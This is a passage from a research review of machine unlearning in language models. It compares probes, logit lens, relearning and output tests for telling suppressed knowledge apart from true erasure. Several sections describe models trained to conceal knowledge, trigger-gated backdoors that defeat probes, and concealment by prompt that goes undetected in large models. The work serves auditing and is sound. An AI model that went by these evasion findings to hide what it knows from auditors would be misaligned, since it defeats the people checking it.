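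Dingeto reads the low scores after RMU and NPO as erasure, but by erasure he means only that no prompt, password or trigger brings the knowledge back. He accepts that fine-tuning might still recover it. Under this definition, the weights could still hold much of the "erased" knowledge. For example, an RMU checkpoint regained biology knowledge through training on school mathematics. Since RMU acts directly on hidden states, we would expect a probe of those states to lose the answer even if the weights still held it.

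The unlearning also affected subjects it did not target. In a run aimed only at computer security, recognition fell to 0.34 in that subject, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Some of the drop in computer security may therefore come from general damage to the model.

The probe needs candidate answers, which Dingeto gets for open questions by sampling several replies from the model. This works only if the true answer is among them. On questions where an honest model had produced both a right and a wrong candidate, the probe chose correctly 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a method that used only the text. This result does not hold for models trained to defeat the probe.

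### Detecting concealment from outside

An auditor with access only to a model's outputs can't use this probe, but the outputs may give the concealment away. To measure what the hidden states add, Dingeto scores the gap between the option that the probe favours and the option $\hat y$ that the model chose:

$$D = \max_j r_j - r_{\hat y}.$$

In the earlier example, a model that answers "Oslo" has $D = 2.1 - 0.3 = 1.8$. A large value suggests concealment, and a small one suggests either honesty or ignorance. The direction for this test was fitted on an unmodified copy of the model, and $D$ was then tested on how well it separates concealed answers from ordinary wrong ones.

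On the password-locked model, $D$ had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for a detector using only output probabilities. On the circuit-broken model, the two were about equal, at 0.85 and 0.86. These models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which the output detector could pick up. In another test, Gemma was told to answer wrongly. As its wrong answers became more confident, the output detector fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the hidden-state detector stayed near 0.95. Hidden states therefore seem most useful when a model conceals knowledge by giving confident wrong answers, though this comparison covers only one model.

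Both detectors need questions on the concealed subject, and an auditor may not know what that subject is. *Seamless Deception* tests whether concealment leaves traces in unrelated text. It uses fine-tuning or a prompt instruction to make models hide what they know about a subject, such as athletes or wars. It then trains a classifier to tell short stories written by these models from those written by their honest originals. The realistic version of the test trains the classifier without using the model under audit or the hidden subject.

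The classifier recognised models fine-tuned with DPO more than 95 per cent of the time, but it usually failed to detect models prompted to conceal knowledge. Even when it was trained on stories from the same model, its accuracy on prompted concealment was at most 73 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Prompted concealment was harder to detect in larger models. In the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the classifier's accuracy on prompted concealment fell as model size increased, while fine-tuned concealment stayed easy to detect. For Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier did no better than guessing on prompted concealment, even after training on stories from the model under audit. It gave every story the same label, and using a larger classifier didn't help.

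One likely reason is that a capable model can follow an instruction about athletes without changing how it writes stories. If so, its stories may contain little trace of concealment. The classifier may not have detected concealment in the fine-tuned models either. Those models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, so it could have been detecting damage, as with the NPO models that Chen, Pal and colleagues tested.

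### Questions a model happens not to know

None of these studies includes a model that was never exposed to the knowledge being tested. Some use questions the model can't answer as a comparison, and others have no comparison with ignorance.

| Study | What stands in for ignorance |
|---|---|
| Epifantsev and colleagues | Nothing; they compare refused with unrefused questions |
| Chen and colleagues | The 25 per cent expected from guessing |
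| Son and colleagues | Questions mostly about invented or nonexistent things |
| Frank | Nothing; he compares sensitive with neutral questions |
| Dingeto | Questions that the model fails when trying to answer |
| *Seamless Deception* | Nothing; the comparison is with honest versions of the same models |

Questions that a model can't answer are a convenient baseline for ignorance, but they may differ from the questions it can answer in more than the model's knowledge. Suppose a model that has never read about a subject gets 55 per cent right when the options contain clues to the answer and 25 per cent when they don't. If 80 per cent of the "known" questions but only 20 per cent of the "unknown" ones have such clues, this model will score 49 per cent on the known questions and 31 per cent on the unknown ones. An unlearned model that scores 35 per cent on the known questions would look ignorant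 compared with the 31 per cent baseline. But it scores 14 points below a model that really is ignorant, which may mean that it is damaged or is avoiding the right answer.

Dingeto's data show some sign of this problem. For the password-locked and circuit-broken models, a detector that used only the text separated concealed answers from unknown ones with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.62, so the two groups of questions can be partly told apart without the models' hidden states. He acknowledges that the probe can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had.

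Kaleem's models could provide the missing comparison. A researcher could fit the recognition direction on the retain people, whose cities both the unlearned and the never-exposed models have learned, and then ask about each forget person, offering her true city and three decoys. Each city is the right answer for the same number of people, so the options alone wouldn't reveal the answer. Models as small as GPT-2, with no training on multiple-choice questions, might not have a usable recognition direction. Testing the present reference first would settle this, because it has learned all the answers.

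## What to conclude when the tests disagree

Kaleem's probes suggest that the unlearned models no longer hold the forget people's cities, but his relearning test on the same models suggests that they do. On Qwen3, the probe readings for NPO and RMU are close to those of the never-exposed model. But after he retrains these models on half of the forget people, they recover more of the other half's cities than the never-exposed model picks up.

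The table gives AUROCs against the never-exposed model, and positions on the scale from 0 (the never-exposed model) to 1 (the present reference).

| Reading | Qwen3, NPO (three seeds) | Qwen3, RMU (one seed) | GPT-2, NPO (two seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC, three-quarters depth | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 to 0.61 at all probed layers |
| Probe AUROC, last layer | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.50 | as above |
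| Probe position | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Lens peak AUROC | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.55 and 0.51 |
| Relearning AUROC | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.69 and 0.61 |
| Relearning position | 0.70 to 0.84 | 3.2 | not given |

The logit lens gives a third result. For NPO on Qwen3, the lens peak is lower than in the never-exposed model, so NPO seems to have pushed the true city down through much of the network as well as at the output. For RMU, the peak is well above the never-exposed level, at position 0.59. On GPT-2, the lens readings for NPO match the never-exposed model's.

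### How large the disagreement is

For NPO, much of the disagreement comes from the position scale. On Qwen3, its AUROCs for the last-layer probe and relearning are both low and almost the same. Since the relearning test has no noise floor, this result could be noise. The GPT-2 seed at 0.69 is better evidence. RMU's gap between 0.50 and 0.82 is the clearest case, although it comes from a single run.

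A position above 1 is possible because the present reference already names every forget person's city and so has almost nothing to gain from retraining. This also leaves the two ends of the scale close together, so a small change in either end moves every position a lot. If the gain is the difference between retraining on forget people and retraining on untaught people, the present reference can show a gain only when retraining on untaught people makes it forget some cities, and the upper end of the scale then measures how easily it forgets them.

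The suppressed references make a better yardstick, and we can switch to them without new data. Dividing one model's position by another's cancels the present reference:

$$\frac{\mathrm{pos}(M)}{\mathrm{pos}(S)} = \frac{\bar d(M) - \bar d(A)}{\bar d(S) - \bar d(A)},$$

where $S$ is a suppressed reference and $A$ the never-exposed model. The suppressed references on Qwen3 have positions from 1.3 to 3.2. NPO's advantage over the never-exposed model is therefore between about a fifth and two thirds of theirs, and RMU's is between one and two and a half times theirs. Kaleem reports a similar comparison for NPO on GPT-2, where the gain is 0.34 to 0.68 of the suppressed references'.

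### Where the RMU probes looked

The RMU result may be explained by where Kaleem took his probe readings. On Qwen3, whose layers are numbered 0 to 27, he let RMU change only the MLPs of layers 18 to 20. The residual stream leaving layer 17 is therefore identical to the present reference's, because the weights up to that point are unchanged, as they are below the frozen boundary of a suppressed reference. He probed only after layer 21 and after the last layer, both above the edit.

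The probe position of 0.00 shows that RMU destroyed the linear trace of the city at those two layers, but it isn't evidence about the layers below them. If a probe after layer 17 can find the city in the present reference, it will find it equally well in the RMU model, which would then be one more suppressed reference. The lens peak, which covers the middle layers, fits this account. So does the speed of relearning, since retraining only has to repair or work around three altered MLPs.

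This doesn't explain the NPO results, because NPO changed every layer.

### Why a model might relearn what a probe can't find

Kaleem used only linear probes, so the city could be present in a form they can't detect. For example, two coordinates of the hidden state might be both +1 or both −1 for people born in Lisbon, and have opposite signs for people born in Oslo. No straight line separates the two groups, but the product of the coordinates does. A small non-linear classifier could detect this pattern if we tested it on people outside its training data and also ran it on the never-exposed models. It would need many more people than the four per city in the forget set.

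Another explanation is that the weights are still close to those that gave the answers. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) gives the most striking evidence for this. Unlearning a set of atypical aeroplane photographs lowered an image classifier's accuracy on them to about 50 per cent, but fine-tuning it on the retain set alone then raised that accuracy to nearly 100 per cent. A classifier retrained from scratch without those photographs stayed at 50 per cent after the same fine-tuning. Accuracy recovered less after unlearning methods that moved the weights further from the original.

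Even in a very simple model, relearning one group of forgotten examples can restore another group that depends on the same weights. In one logistic-regression experiment in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025), relearning one forgotten group raised accuracy on a different forgotten group by 0.91. Accuracy recovered more when the groups overlapped more.

However, distance alone doesn't predict how much unlearned knowledge returns. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used unlearning on facts about TOFU's invented authors in two sizes of Llama-3.2, then fine-tuned the models only on retained facts. A lower leakage score below means that the model reproduces less of the forgotten text.

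| Model | Distance from original weights | Leakage, before → after | General ability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, never-exposed | – | 0.064 → 0.063 | 0.596 → 0.597 |
| 1B, NPO | 0.748 | 0.126 → 0.215 | 0.487 → 0.603 |
| 1B, RMU | 0.769 | 0.105 → 0.412 | 0.561 → 0.602 |
| 3B, never-exposed | – | 0.064 → 0.071 | 0.658 → 0.655 |
| 3B, NPO | 1.506 | 0.082 → 0.108 | 0.663 → 0.665 |
| 3B, RMU | 1.488 | 0.054 → 0.123 | 0.664 → 0.664 |

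At each size, NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, yet RMU regained about three times as much. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues argue that relearning depends on which weights move. In a linear layer, the gradient on a weight is proportional to the input that reaches it, so fine-tuning on retained facts can't restore an altered weight that receives input only from the forgotten facts. Across healthy checkpoints, their score for placing changes in such weights predicted relearning better than distance did (rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.36). But the score is close to zero for both NPO and RMU, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

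The remaining explanation is general damage, which the table also helps assess. Fine-tuning the 1B NPO model raised its general ability by 0.116, so repairing general damage may explain some of the leakage that returned. Repair can't easily explain the result for the 3B RMU model, whose leakage more than doubled while its general ability didn't change. Kaleem found a similar pattern on Qwen3, where RMU relearned fastest even though, unlike NPO, it did no detectable damage to the answer probabilities for the control people.

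### An experiment to separate damage from old weights

A never-exposed model is an incomplete control for relearning because it has no damage from unlearning to repair. A better control could be a student model trained from random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs on everything except the forget people. The student would copy the unlearned model's flawed behavior without inheriting its weights. The distillation text must exclude the forget people because an over-suppressed unlearned model gives the true city an unusually low probability, from which the student could learn which city is correct.

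The next step is to retrain both models on half of the people in the forget set and score them on the other half. The student should gain as much as the unlearned model if retraining only repairs how the unlearned model answers questions, and less if the unlearned model's gain depends on something in the old weights.

Lee and colleagues ran something close to this when they distilled unlearned models, including ones treated with RMU, into students with random weights. The students kept the unlearned behaviour but relearned substantially more slowly than the models they were distilled from, which favours the explanation that fast relearning depends on the old weights. The study tested Korean and arithmetic and retrained on the forgotten skill itself. Nobody has yet tried the version with held-out facts.

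There is an easier check for Kaleem's data. Repair alone can't raise a model's accuracy much above 8 per cent on his balanced cities, so raw accuracies on the held-out people would show whether the NPO models have recovered anything more.

Neither check can separate a stored fact from weights that are merely close to storing it, since either could bring back the held-out cities.

### What counts as removed

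The tests disagree partly because researchers define "removed" differently. Dingeto counts an answer as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back, even if light fine-tuning would. Hu and colleagues consider an answer only obfuscated if a little retraining restores it. Siddiqui and colleagues make the relearning standard precise by requiring that, after the same retraining, the unlearned model be no more accurate on held-out forgotten examples than a model never trained on them.

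Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the answer that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to prompt $x$, and $y$ for the forgotten fact. Dingeto's condition is that

$$f_\theta(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ that does not supply } y,$$

lucky guesses aside. The relearning researchers ask whether there is a small change $\Delta$, reached by training that doesn't supply $y$, for which

$$f_{\theta+\Delta}(x) = y.$$

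An RMU model might fail on every prompt as it stands, yet give the answers again after an hour of retraining. The knowledge is then "erased" for users who can only prompt the model, but "suppressed" for someone who has a copy of its weights and can retrain it.

Hidden-state editing is a hard case for Dingeto's definition. In the study of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing one direction from the hidden states restored more than half of the biology accuracy that RMU had taken away. The weights stayed fixed, but the edit isn't a prompt, password or trigger. A developer could write the same edit into the weights, so the two kinds of recovery are less distinct than they are in the formulas.

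It is also hard to show that no prompt will recover the knowledge. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) tried to remove facts about invented authors from a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One version, trained to say "I don't know" in both the reasoning and the answer, seemed to have forgotten all the facts after four passes through the data. But it still reproduced much of the content when they forced it to skip or shorten its reasoning.

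### From test results to odds

A test result changes the odds that a model is suppressing a fact by a factor that depends on how the test performs on reference models:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{suppressed})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{never-exposed})}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a probe test gives a positive result for 90 per cent of suppressed references (its hit rate) and 10 per cent of never-exposed ones (its false-alarm rate). Suppose also that we start with even odds that a reference was suppressed. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.10, giving 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 per cent. A negative result multiplies them by 0.10/0.90, giving 1 to 9, or 10 per cent.

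If a relearning test has a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, a positive result multiplies the odds by 7. When the probe is negative and relearning is positive, as with RMU, the two results almost cancel out, leaving odds of 7 to 9, or a probability of 44 per cent. This assumes that the tests err independently.

This calculation assumes that the probe's hit rate, measured on models with frozen lower layers, also holds for the model under test. If the probe detects only 20 per cent of models that hide facts the way real unlearning does, a negative result barely lowers the odds of suppression, multiplying them by 0.80/0.90. Combined with the positive relearning result, this gives odds of about 6 to 1 in favour of suppression. The same pair of results can therefore support very different conclusions, depending on how well the reference models represent the one being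 tested.

Yang and Yeung measured how a test's hit rate depends on the way knowledge is hidden. Their rank test on reworded questions falsely flagged one of 45 never-exposed models. It caught 35 of 45 models that routed questions about forgotten names to the base model, because the forget facts showed no drift from the base model while the comparison facts did. It caught only 17 of 45 when the present model had 10 subtracted from the scores of the forgotten answers. Passing this test therefore divides the odds of routing by more than four, but the odds of score subtraction by only about 1.6.

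The likelihood ratios of two positive tests can't simply be multiplied if the tests tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a probe and a lens each have a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. If their errors were independent, two positive results would multiply the odds of suppression by 81. But both tests read the residual stream, so their errors may overlap. If both are positive for 86 per cent of suppressed models and 8 per cent of never-exposed ones, the factor is 0.86/0.08, or about 11, hardly more than the 9 from one test.

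Peleg and colleagues correlate the success of example prompts with the distance between batch directions (−0.51) and with the length of the average direction (+0.51). These two measures are effectively the same test because, for unit vectors, both the average squared distance ($2 - 2\bar c$) and the length depend only on $\bar c$, the average cosine between the vectors. Peleg and colleagues note that the second correlation is "not an independent confirmation" of the first.

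The odds also compare the wrong states for an unlearned model. We already know it has seen the facts, so the question is whether it still holds them or has lost them. Never-exposed models stand in for models that have lost the facts, but they lack the damage that unlearning can leave, so the real false-alarm rate may be higher.

### What each result allows us to conclude

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
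|---|---|---|
| Outputs or hidden states differ from a never-exposed model's by more than the noise floor | The model's state differs from ignorance | Whether it holds the answers, since damage or over-suppression could cause the difference |
| A probe or lens finds the true answer more often than in a never-exposed model, for people outside any training data it used | The hidden states carry information about that particular answer | Whether the model uses this information |
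| Adding a direction to the hidden states changes the answer, and control directions don't | The direction can cause the model to choose an answer | Whether the model needs it, and where else the information might be |
| Retraining restores facts that it doesn't supply, faster than in both controls | The weights contain information about those facts | Whether any prompt can bring them out |

A causal claim requires controls like those in Dingeto's steering experiment. He compared his recognition direction with random ones, and he also tried the direction that raises a wrong option's letter at the output, which never made Gemma-2-9B choose that option. This is good evidence that the model uses the recognition direction before it selects a letter. But removing the recognition direction didn't establish that the model needs it.

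Kaleem ran no causal test. His RMU model differs from the never-exposed model and recovers faster, and the lens results suggest that its middle layers carry answer-specific information. His NPO models clearly differ from the never-exposed model in their answer probabilities, but the evidence that they recover faster is weaker.

### Why passing every test doesn't prove absence

A tester can try only a limited number of prompts. A developer could train a model to name Ilka Moravent's birth city only after a particular four-token sequence. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about six million trillion such sequences, and a tester who never tried the right one would see a model that behaved as if it had forgotten the city.

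Passing several tests is weak evidence that a model lacks some knowledge if the tests all examine outputs. Yang and Yeung ran every output test they had on their 45 score-subtraction models, including limits on how far a model could be from a reference model never exposed to the knowledge. Twelve passed every test, although their weights were identical to those of the model that had the knowledge. Subtracting 10 from the scores of the suppressed answers happened to give them roughly the same probability as in the reference model. Retraining the models or inspecting their internal workings would have revealed that the knowledge was still there.

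Internal tests can fail too. Dingeto trained a model to answer correctly only after a trigger, and to keep his recognition score near zero when the trigger was absent. The probe's accuracy fell to its level on questions the model didn't know, even after he refitted the probe, but the model still scored 0.71 with the trigger. A retraining test is also limited by its training budget.

### How far the results carry

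Kaleem's conflicting results come from two very small models and one-token facts. Both results have also appeared with RMU in larger models, but in separate studies. In Dingeto's study, recognition scores fell to about the level for unknown questions in a 7-billion-parameter and a 9-billion-parameter model. Ataee and Triantafillou report that Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 points of accuracy when modestly retrained after RMU. In Zephyr-7B, however, recognition fell from 0.91 only to 0.46 with RMU and 0.51 with NPO. Nobody in these studies ran both tests on one large model and compared it with a version never exposed to the material.

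The probe results may not carry over to other kinds of knowledge. NPO didn't change the accuracy of Rupa and Andy's probe for memorised passages, so NPO doesn't always reduce probe accuracy to the level of a never-exposed model. This is compatible with Kaleem's finding, because his probe has to predict a particular answer.

Relearning results also vary with the data. *UNO* (2025) describes image generators that had unlearned one class and were then retrained for 50 updates on 20 examples. Every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than a retrained control did when the data were handwritten digits, and more when they were photographs of faces. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned and retrained classifiers behaved alike on typical photographs and differed only on atypical ones, which a model has to memorise individually. A model also has to memorise an arbitrary birth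 city, so Kaleem's facts may be the kind most likely to return.

A fact that training was meant to remove can still appear elsewhere in a longer answer. When Yoon and colleagues trained a reasoning model to replace only its final answers with "I don't know", it scored 0.92 for forgetting in those answers but 0.08 in the reasoning before them, where 1 means complete forgetting. A test that reads one token at the end of a prompt would have missed nearly everything the model still wrote.
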